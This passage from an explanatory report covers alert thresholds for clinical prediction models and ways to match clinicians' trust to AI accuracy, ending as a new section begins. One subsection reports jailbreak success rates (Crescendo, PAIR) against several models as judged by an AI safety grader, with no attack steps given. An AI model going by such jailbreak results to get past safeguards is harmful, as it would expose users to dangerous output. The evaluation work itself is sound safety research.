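Suppose that acting on a true case does an amount of good B, and acting on a non-case does an amount of harm H. For a patient with risk p, the expected value of acting is p × B − (1 − p) × H. At the lowest risk worth acting on, this is exactly zero, so H = B × p/(1 − p). If one true case acted on counts as 1, each false alert therefore costs p/(1 − p). Adding these up over n patients and dividing by n gives the net benefit:

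net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives and FP is the number of false positives. At a threshold probability (p) of 10%, each false positive subtracts one-ninth as much as a true positive adds.

In the Michigan study, version 1 with a threshold of 6 produced 843 true and 6,128 false alerts in 38,455 hospitalizations. That is 21.9 true and 159.4 false alerts per 1,000 hospitalizations. At a p of 10%, subtracting 159.4 ÷ 9, or 17.7, for the false alerts leaves a net benefit of about 4. The alert is then as valuable as one that found 4 septic patients per 1,000 hospitalizations with no false alarms.

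The formula also works for the two simplest policies, which are to check every patient and to check nobody.

| p | False alerts worth accepting per true case | Alert at threshold 6 | Check everyone | Check nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | +13.5 | +17.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | +4.2 | −37 | 0 |
| 12.1% | 7.3 | 0 | −62 | 0 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −6.2 | −98 | 0 |

(The last three columns give net benefit per 1,000 hospitalizations.)

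At a p of 15%, the alert does more harm than good. Its net benefit is zero when p equals its positive predictive value, 12.1%, because the harm from false alerts then equals the benefit from true ones. At 5%, the alert has a positive net benefit, but checking everyone would be better. The alert is better than both checking everyone and checking no one only if p is between 5.4% and 12.1%. The lower limit is the share of unflagged patients who had sepsis. If staff would act at a risk below that, they should check the unflagged patients too.

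So version 1 at this threshold is worth having only for a team that would check between about 8 and 18 patients to find one with sepsis. It may be worthwhile for even fewer teams, because the calculation counts one check per flagged patient, but a patient can trigger several alerts.

### Why p is not the model's score

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains p with the example of a prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a p of 10%. In effect, the doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The value of p can differ between patients. A young father who is very worried about cancer might accept a biopsy at a lower risk than an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. Vickers and colleagues therefore plot net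 benefit over a range of reasonable values, up to 20% for this biopsy.

Sometimes p can be calculated from evidence about the treatment. In another of their examples, a preventive drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a side effect as serious as a heart attack in 1% of patients. At a heart attack risk of 10%, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect per 100 patients, so p is 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, p would be 5%.

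A hospital has to decide on p without using a prediction model or its scores, and then find the score at which its own patients' observed risk reaches p. The two numbers are the same only if the score is a well-calibrated probability, and a score of 6 on Epic's scale does not mean a 6% risk.

The observed risk at the threshold is also lower than the positive predictive value, which is an average over everyone flagged. At Michigan, 12% of all patients who reached 6 had sepsis, but those who barely reached it were probably at lower risk than those who reached 30. A team with a p of 12% would gain nothing from a threshold of 6, but might gain from a higher threshold that left out the patients at lowest risk. The negative figure in the table for a p of 15% therefore applies only to the threshold of 6.

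### Alert budgets

A threshold can have a positive net benefit and still produce more alerts than a team can answer. Martin-Loeches and Cai propose that developers agree on an alert budget with the team before they train the model. Their example is a 20-bed intensive care unit whose software scores each patient six times a day, which makes 120 scores a day. If 5% of scores pass the threshold, staff receive six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. With a positive predictive value of 20%, about five of the six daily alerts will need no action.

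If the team will accept no more than two alerts a day, at most 2 of the day's 120 scores (1.7%) can pass the threshold. If it also wants at least one alert in three to need action, the positive predictive value must be at least 33%. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these figures are illustrations and that an acceptable number depends on staffing, how disruptive the alerts are and the harm from a missed case.

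An alert budget also limits sensitivity. If the software sends two alerts a day and one-third of them are correct, it will find two cases every three days. If two patients deteriorate on a typical day, it will catch only a third of them. The team should do this calculation before it agrees to the budget.

Comparing the budget with p can show what needs to change. Suppose the budget allows alerts for the top 1.7% of scores, and p is 10%. If patients just above the cut-off have a 4% risk, some alerts are not worth sending even though staff have time for them, and the hospital should raise the threshold. If those patients have a 30% risk, the budget excludes other patients the team would want to check, so the unit needs more staff or a more accurate model.

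### Fixed sensitivity and Youden's index

Many developers instead choose the threshold that catches a fixed share of cases, which COMPOSER's team set at 80%. This makes sense if missing a case is very harmful, but it doesn't limit false alerts. When Wong and colleagues set version 2 of Epic's model to catch 60% of septic patients at each of four health systems, the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%.

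Another common choice is the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It looks neutral because it involves no explicit judgement about harms. But Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that it contains a hidden one, which depends on prevalence. The net benefit formula gives the same result. With p equal to the prevalence, it simplifies to:

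net benefit = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The threshold with the highest Youden's index is therefore the best one for somebody whose p equals the prevalence. At Michigan, where 6.6% of patients had sepsis, it would suit a team willing to accept 14 false alerts to catch one more case. In a hospital where 3% had sepsis, it would suit a team willing to accept 32. Smits objects that decision makers are unlikely to weigh the two errors differently from one population to another. Lung cancer is more prevalent in men than in women, but an oncologist would hardly care less about missing it in a man for that reason.

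Smits accepts Youden's index in some situations. The index suits a rare disease for which a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment, where many false positives are acceptable. It also suits a common disease for which a positive result leads to an invasive procedure, where few are acceptable. However, it fits these situations only because the harms happen to match the prevalence.

The figures in *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* show how far the methods can disagree. The researchers trained a model to identify poor wellbeing among adults in informal settlements in Indian cities. The table assumes that everyone above the cut-off gets a referral and a missed case is four times as bad as a needless referral, which makes p 20%.

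| Cut-off | True cases referred | Needless referrals | Positive predictive value | Net benefit, in true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 207 | 150 | 58% | 169.5 |
| 0.15 | 195 | 99 | 66% | 170.3 |
| 0.25 | 192 | 66 | 74% | 175.5 |
| 0.35 | about 182 | about 43 | 81% | about 171 |

Youden's index is highest at a threshold of 0.075 because there were about six non-cases for each case, so the index counts a missed case as equal to six needless referrals. Requiring at least 90% sensitivity also leads to 0.075. Net benefit is highest at 0.25, and a programme that could handle only 230 referrals would have to use 0.35. The researchers used Youden's index to compare models, but they say the right threshold depends on each programme's resources.

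Youden's index also tends to select a different cut-off for each model, as *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out, whereas p does not depend on the model. A hospital that replaces its software may therefore need a new score threshold, but its p should stay the same unless the treatment or the harms have changed.

### Testing the threshold on new patients

A threshold tends to perform better on the data used to choose it than on new patients. Suppose a hospital wants 90% sensitivity and has records of 20 true cases. It sets the threshold at the score that exactly 18 of them reach. Sensitivity in these records is 90% by construction, so that figure doesn't show how the threshold will perform on new patients. For them, the expected sensitivity is 86% (18 ÷ 21), and the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 97%. With 200 true cases, the expected figure is almost 90% and the plausible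 range narrows to about 85% to 93%.

The second set of patients must also be large enough. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes and concluded that a validation needs at least 100 true cases, and ideally 200 or more. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warns that many validation studies are too small to be reliable, and recommends calculating the sample size for each model and setting instead of using a rule of thumb. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, extend these calculations to models that use a threshold to classify patients.

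The Michigan figures show why a rule of thumb can be inadequate. At a p of 10%, the net benefit of about 4 per 1,000 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 6. With only 3,000 hospitalizations, the researchers would still have had about 200 true cases. But the interval would have run from about −1 to 10, so they could not have been confident that the alert did more good than harm.

Vickers and colleagues consider confidence intervals less important for this kind of decision. Someone choosing between two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. This is right when a person must choose now and neither option takes more money or effort than the other. But a hospital can usually wait and collect more data, and introducing an alert takes money and training. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help to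 decide whether more research is necessary, which is often what the hospital needs to know.

Some validation studies don't test a specific alert threshold. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested Duke University's sepsis model on 205,005 emergency encounters at four sites in another health system in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025). The AUROC was excellent, at 0.906 to 0.960, and the researchers call the performance strong and robust. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25. A hospital would still need to know how many alerts its staff would receive at a threshold it might use.

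### The silent trial

Old records can't show whether the software will receive the same data in the same form once it is live. In a silent trial, the software scores current patients without showing the results to the people treating them, so the alerts can't affect the care or the labels.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction that will need surgery. Because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful, the clinicians chose a threshold intended to catch 90% of obstructions. The model did well on a random fifth of the original images, but the team found a serious fault when they ran it silently at their Toronto children's hospital from August to December 2020.

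| | Original images | First silent trial | First silent trial, images corrected | Second silent trial, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Specificity | 69% | 0% | 26% | 52% |

(The figures are for the version that uses only images.)

In the first silent trial, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, of which 136 were obstructed. The team first suspected changes in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The team had trained the model on processed JPEG images, but the new images were PNG files. Saving them as JPEGs brought the AUROC back to 0.84.

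The threshold was still wrong after the correction. It was meant to catch 90% of obstructions but caught 99%, and it wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the healthy or self-resolving kidneys. A higher threshold could have avoided many of these false positives and still met the target. A model's AUROC can therefore recover while its threshold remains unsuitable.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value would both have been misleading about the failure. Sensitivity rose to 100% when the model broke. The broken model's positive predictive value was 26%, because 26% of the kidneys were obstructed. This was higher than the repaired model's value of about 20% in the second silent trial, where only about 11% were obstructed.

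The team tried several corrections on the first trial's images, so good results on those images could partly come from choosing a correction that happened to suit them. They were right to run a second trial with 711 new kidneys. Sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup they checked, but some subgroups were very small. For example, the model detected all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but that result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

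Silent trials don't always find a problem. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies of clinical AI after development, contrasts Kwong's result with a study by Schinkel and colleagues, in which a model's performance stayed stable while clinicians couldn't see its output. It also cites a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found large differences in terminology and reporting and no formal guidance on how to run one. A hospital that reads "tested in a silent trial" should therefore ask how long the trial lasted, how many true cases it included and whether the team had fixed the threshold beforehand.

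A silent trial can also help to set the threshold. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team ran an AI system for chest X-rays without showing its output to radiologists, then used the results to configure it. A hospital that does this needs another silent period to test the new settings. It also can't learn from a silent trial how staff will respond to the alerts.

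### Drift and rechecking

After an alert goes live, changes in patients, equipment or clinical practice can make its threshold unsuitable. Suppose 5% of scores in the 20-bed unit exceed the threshold, and a new laboratory test then raises every patient's score by 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 9% will now exceed it, and staff will receive 11 alerts a day instead of six, even though the AUROC stays the same.

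El Arab and colleagues found examples of this pattern. In one study they reviewed, calibration got worse while the AUROC stayed fairly stable. In another, clinically important changes in the data had no obvious effect on overall performance. In a third, false positives were linked to the scanner's manufacturer. A hospital that checks only the AUROC once a year could miss all three problems.

Rechecking is harder than the first validation because the alert now influences the outcomes. Suppose the software flags 400 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, giving a positive predictive value of 25%. If staff prevent 40 of these deteriorations, the records will show only 60, and the positive predictive value will appear to fall to 15%. Developers who retrained the model on these records would be using 40 high-risk patients as examples of safe ones. El Arab and colleagues cite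 a study by Kim and colleagues that found this kind of feedback could make a successful model appear to get worse. The bias can also make a model look better, as when a sepsis alert prompts the orders that count towards a sepsis diagnosis.

It makes sense to recheck different measures at different intervals. A hospital can count alerts every day without labels, and a sudden change in the count is a reason to look for a technical cause. It can estimate positive predictive value each month by reviewing a sample of flagged patients, and should record whether staff treated them because of the alert. Estimating sensitivity takes longer because it also requires a random sample of unflagged patients. Software updates, new laboratory tests and changes in how staff write notes should trigger a new check. Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend deciding in advance which results will lead to recalibration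 and who can suspend the alert.

### Cut-offs for AI judges

An AI judge's cut-off can affect a safety result more than the choice of model. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to sort answers to harmful requests into five categories, including full compliance, partial compliance and two kinds of refusal. A strict cut-off counts only full compliance as a successful attack, while a lenient one also counts partial compliance.

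| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, average of six models | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Crescendo attack on GPT-4o | 28% | 73% |
| Crescendo attack on Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 83% |
| PAIR attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 98% |

The choice of cut-off changes the average for direct requests by only 1.3 percentage points, but it changes the result for Crescendo on Gemini 3 Flash by 56 points. The two models that faced Crescendo look equally safe under the strict cut-off but differ by ten points under the lenient one. A developer who compared the cut-offs only on direct requests would have wrongly concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

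Evaluators can follow the same steps as a hospital. They first decide what a flag is for, such as blocking an answer, sending it to a person or adding it to a published rate. They then write down whether partial help counts as harmful, and have people label answers by that rule without seeing the judge's verdict. They need a separate sample for each model and type of test, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Wang and colleagues tested six models with five kinds of attack, so 100 labels for each combination would mean 3,000 in total. If only 3% of answers in a combination are harmful, 100 random labels will include about three harmful answers, too few to estimate sensitivity. Evaluators do better to label all the flagged answers and a random share of the rest, and weight them as in the hospital example.

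Evaluators can use half of the labels to choose the cut-off and the other half to test it. For a new model, they can run the equivalent of a silent trial by having people independently grade a random sample and comparing those grades with the judge's before publishing anything. They have reason to repeat the check when there is a new version of the judge, the model or the attack.

The best cut-off depends on the purpose. If people will read every flagged answer, the evaluators can use net benefit, with p based on the harm of missing a harmful answer and the effort of reading a safe one. If they only want to measure how often a model gives harmful answers, they can correct for the judge's known errors and choose the cut-off that gives the most precise corrected rate. Suppose 3% of 1,000 answers are harmful. A cut-off with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity gives a corrected rate with a standard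 error of about 1.3 percentage points. A stricter one with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points but misses three times as many harmful answers, so it would be better for measuring the rate and could be much worse for blocking dangerous answers.

### When moving the threshold can't help

Changing the threshold shifts the balance between missed cases and false alerts, but it can't make the score more informative. If patients with and without the condition have the same distribution of scores, any threshold flags the same share of both groups. Suppose 66 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and the score is unrelated to it. A threshold that flags 200 patients catches about 13 cases, and one that flags 100 catches about 7. The positive predictive value is 6.6% either way, no better than picking patients at random.

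In Kwong's first silent trial, an extreme example, the AUROC was 0.50 with a zero-width confidence interval, which suggests that the model gave every kidney practically the same score. Any threshold would have flagged all of them or none. The AI judge JailJudge had a milder form of the same problem in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

A model with a low AUROC may still have a useful threshold, because its highest scores may identify a small group at high risk even if it ranks the other patients poorly. To check, a hospital can sort patients into bands by score and calculate the share of true cases in each band. If the share reaches p in the top bands, a high threshold may be worthwhile. If it is about the same in every band, or never reaches p, the hospital needs to correct the input data, find a better model or do without the alert.

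## Which methods bring trust into line with accuracy

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves some alerts and verdicts wrong, so people must still decide which ones to follow. Designers have tried to help by stating how accurate the software is, explaining its advice, asking people for their own answer before they see the software's advice, training them, and passing uncertain cases to a person. A method works if it widens the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

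### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers can ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and then let them revise. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with two rates devised by Schemmer and colleagues. Both rates count only cases in which the advice could change the outcome:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong answers for which the AI was right

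relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right answers for which the AI was wrong

A person who always follows the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at random half the time scores 50% on both. The two rates total 100% for anyone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. A total above 100% shows that people can tell good advice from bad, or at least know when their own answer is weak.

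Average accuracy can hide a change in these rates. Suppose a physician answers 200 cases. Her first answer and the AI's are both right in 100 cases and both wrong in 20. Only the AI's is right in 60, and only hers is right in 20. The hospital then adds explanations to the AI's advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 30 of 60 (50%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
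| Right answers kept | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Final accuracy | 73% | 75% |

Accuracy rises by two points, but she now gives up 12 right answers instead of four. The explanations have made her more willing to switch but worse at choosing when to switch, since the two rates now add up to 110%, down from 130%. Accuracy rises only because the AI is usually right when they disagree. If each had been right in 40 of the 80 disagreements, the same change in her behaviour would have lowered accuracy from 76% to 72%.

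Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw its answers. They did not simply adopt its answers: they corrected 64.3% of their wrong answers when CORA was right and kept 64.6% of their right answers when it was wrong. But these rates depended heavily on whether a physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

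| | Citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right answers kept | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was reasonable for physicians to give weight to citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought the citations supported its answer and on 65.8% of the others. A wrong answer with a convincing citation could still mislead them. The study can't show that citations caused the difference, because physicians judged the support themselves, and someone who already found an answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously.

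*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds limited research on which of several competing approaches is valid across fields. Measuring these two rates requires people to write down an answer before they see the advice, and doing so may change how they use it.

### Stated accuracy and warnings about individual cases

Physicians can use a general accuracy figure to judge how much to trust a system on average, but not to judge which of its answers to doubt. Qazi and colleagues combined such a figure with a warning about each case, after their first trial had shown that planted errors mislead AI-trained physicians.

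In a randomized trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also received a "nudge". The top of their panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and each recommendation below it had a numerical rating and a traffic light, based on the average rating of three language models from different companies.

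In the trial's registration by Qazi and colleagues, the light is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy was 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 85% and 60% would average 80% and turn the light red.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial's abstract gives only this average over all six cases, so it's unclear whether the nudge also made physicians less likely to follow correct advice. The nudge could have raised scores by about 15 points on the three cases with errors and changed nothing on the others, or raised them by 20 points on the cases with errors and lowered them by five on the rest. A hospital whose system is usually right would benefit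 much less in the second situation, and might be worse off.

The planted errors may also have made the warnings look better than they would be in practice. The researchers altered recommendations that ChatGPT had written. Other language models may easily detect an alteration they would not have made, but they are less likely to detect a natural mistake that they would also make. One of the three raters in the registered design was GPT-5.1, the model that wrote the recommendations, so its ratings were not independent of the advice.

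The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the benefit may come from only one of them. The traffic light is the more plausible cause, because the benchmark figure is the same for right and wrong advice. The benchmark figure can also be badly out of date if the software has started to malfunction.

### Explanations

An explanation can help a person reject wrong advice if it exposes a mistake, such as relying on a symptom the patient doesn't have, and the person checks it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task alone.

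Regulators have recommended explaining AI predictions to limit the harm from faulty models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, they assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without them, for a total of 457. However, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572 participants.

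The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Some of the predictions came from a systematically biased model. The explanations drew on the X-ray image. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
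|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians lost 11 points when they used the biased model, and the explanations reduced that loss by only about two points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased against particular groups of patients, so many may not have thought to look for such bias.

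Written reasoning might be easier to check than marks on an image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each. A control group had no AI support. The others saw one of three types of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's natural mistakes in place.

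| | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists agreed when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(Ranges show the results for correct and incorrect explanations.)

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. It may help compared with the list, but radiologists who saw reasoning agreed with wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have made them better at resisting errors.

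Part of the benefit probably came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage of reasoning over a diagnosis alone remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with a diagnosis alone. Accuracy that high suggests that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of these cases, so they provide little evidence of how radiologists handle its errors.

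Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list, such as the list of five, also discourages physicians from thinking of a diagnosis that isn't on it, because the list looks complete.

Experiments outside medicine also find that explanations make people more willing to follow advice of any quality. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but they had a similar effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations adopted more correct advice than those who saw feature-based ones, but they kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation.

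Two reviews of medical research are similarly cautious. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and concluded that explanations can increase trust in incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an image-based explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

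### Recording one's own judgement first

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's advice. The simplest way is to require them to record their own answer first. This should prevent the AI's suggestion from anchoring their thinking. *AI Watchdog* cites research on simple, single decisions in which forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias among 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

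*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing with an AI that became less accurate during the study. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants were forced to record an answer before they saw the AI's classification, and the other half saw the classification first.

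Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of participants who answered first did not get significantly worse, so they were evidently giving up right answers when the AI disagreed. Their confidence in those initial answers also fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's stated accuracy of 96% may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

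Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Real malfunctions may be subtler or intermittent, so this experiment doesn't show how often doctors would notice one in a clinic. But it suggests that a hospital shouldn't depend on individual clinicians to discover that its software has failed. Staff who monitor results across many patients are more likely to notice.

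Forcing people to make their own assessment before they see advice can also reduce the benefit of good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to use a version of GPT-4 either from the start or after writing their own assessment. Physicians who used the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who wrote first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, the first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

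The AI scored about 90% on its own, and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians usually gained by following it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about protection from wrong advice. Writing first also did not guarantee two independent opinions. Physicians pasted their answers into the software along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. Software could avoid this by completing its own assessment before it receives the physician's.

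Designers could make forcing less of a burden by using it only when overtrust is likely. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), making people pause when they reported high trust reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their final decisions. Showing a ten-second "AI is thinking" message when trust was low did not lead people to use the advice better. A hospital would need to measure trust during work, and asking about it often would interrupt staff further.

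### Training

Training could teach people what kinds of mistakes a system makes and how to check for them, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians still followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course. The nudge trial also admitted only physicians with at least ten hours of training, so its result may not apply to physicians with less training.

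*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then practised with a chatbot. According to the paper, research on automation bias at this stage of training is limited. To measure what a course achieves, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to take it later, give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice, and compare how often each group follows each kind. If the trained group kept more of its own right answers when the advice was wrong, but corrected fewer of its own wrong answers when the advice was right, the course might only have taught general suspicion.

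Experience alone may not be enough to bring trust into line with accuracy. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from patient outcomes that contradicted an AI's classifications. The researchers did not tell participants whether the AI had been validated, and they think participants probably assumed it had. Feedback might work better if people first learned that the system was experimental, but the experiments did not test this.

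### Passing uncertain cases to a person

With deferral, the software decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. If the aim is accuracy alone, it should send a case to a person whenever the person is more likely to get it right. A hospital or evaluator with few reviewers would send them fewer cases.

Suppose an AI grades 1,000 answers, 700 easy and 300 hard. Alone, it grades 97% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly, for a total of 859. A person grades 85% of the hard ones correctly. If the AI reports 97% confidence on easy answers and 60% on hard ones, and every answer below 85% confidence goes to the person, the person gets exactly the hard ones. Now suppose the AI is overconfident and also reports 97% confidence on 250 of the hard answers.

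| | Accurate confidence | Inflated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the AI decides | 700 | 950 |
| Errors among them | 21 | 121 |
| Answers a person decides | 300 | 50 |
| Right answers in total | 934 | about 872 |

Most of the benefit disappears, and 100 more errors never reach the person. Raising the threshold won't help, because those 250 hard answers have the same reported confidence as the easy ones. If the AI had reported 90% for all the hard answers, their confidence would still be inflated, but a threshold of 95% would separate them from the easy ones. Before using deferral, evaluators need to know both how accurate the AI is at each level of confidence and whether its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Said and Sani's judge was highly confident in almost every verdict, so deferral would probably send very few of its errors to a person.

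Underconfidence wastes time. If the AI reported 80% confidence for the easy answers, the 85% threshold would send all 1,000 answers to the person.

Software can also defer when a case is unfamiliar, as COMPOSER does when it marks a patient as "indeterminate". This can catch some confident errors, but not errors on patients who look ordinary. Under any deferral rule, people have to check a random sample of the cases the software did not defer to find its confident mistakes.

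### How the methods compare

| Method | Effect on accuracy | Protection from wrong advice | Cost in time | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy with case-level warnings | +7.6 points over advice alone | Likely, but the average doesn't separate right from wrong advice | A few seconds to read | One randomized trial with planted errors |
| Explanations | About +1 to +7 points over advice alone | Little or none in most studies | About half a minute to read step-by-step reasoning | Several randomized experiments |
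| Own answer first | No overall gain over seeing the AI first | None as the AI failed in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per case | Two small randomized trials and mixed results elsewhere |
| Training | Unknown | Not enough by itself | 10 to 20 hours per person | No trained and untrained groups compared in the trials above |
| Deferral | +1.6 points in a fact-checking experiment | None for confident errors | A full review of each deferred case | Cutoff chosen and tested on the same data |

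The half minute for explanations is an estimate based on the 126 extra words that radiologists had to read in Spitzer and colleagues' study. The time for answering first comes from Everett and colleagues' study, where physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

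Case-level warnings have the most encouraging result, but the experiment needs repeating with naturally occurring errors and with results reported separately for right and wrong advice. Explanations have been studied more, and most of the evidence shows that they don't reliably help people reject wrong advice. All the medical experiments in the table used written cases, stored images or recordings instead of real care, usually without interruptions and without patients who could be harmed. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" category has been in use in two emergency departments, but the study of the system's effect on care didn't evaluate the rule for deferring separately.

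The closest evidence for evaluators of AI systems comes from Jain and colleagues, who studied explanations, displayed confidence and deferral with crowdworkers. Showing the AI's verdict with its confidence led raters to accept more wrong verdicts, which seems to conflict with the nudge trial. But that comparison used only sentences where the AI's confidence was low, so the number could do little to help raters tell which verdicts were wrong.

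When OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench Pro, they recorded their own opinions first as a precaution, not as an experiment. Other evaluation teams could use the same step to measure overtrust by comparing reviewers' first and final labels with a careful reference standard. If reviewers often abandoned correct labels when the judge was wrong, the team would know that human review of the verdicts offered little protection.

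## What evidence is required before automated judgements are accepted

An alert can be accurate, and clinicians can trust it to the right degree and respond sensibly, without the patient benefiting, for example because treatment had already begun. Researchers have measured how some alerts affect deaths and complications, and the results are much less consistent than the accuracy figures. Regulators rarely require such studies.

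### Four kinds of evidence

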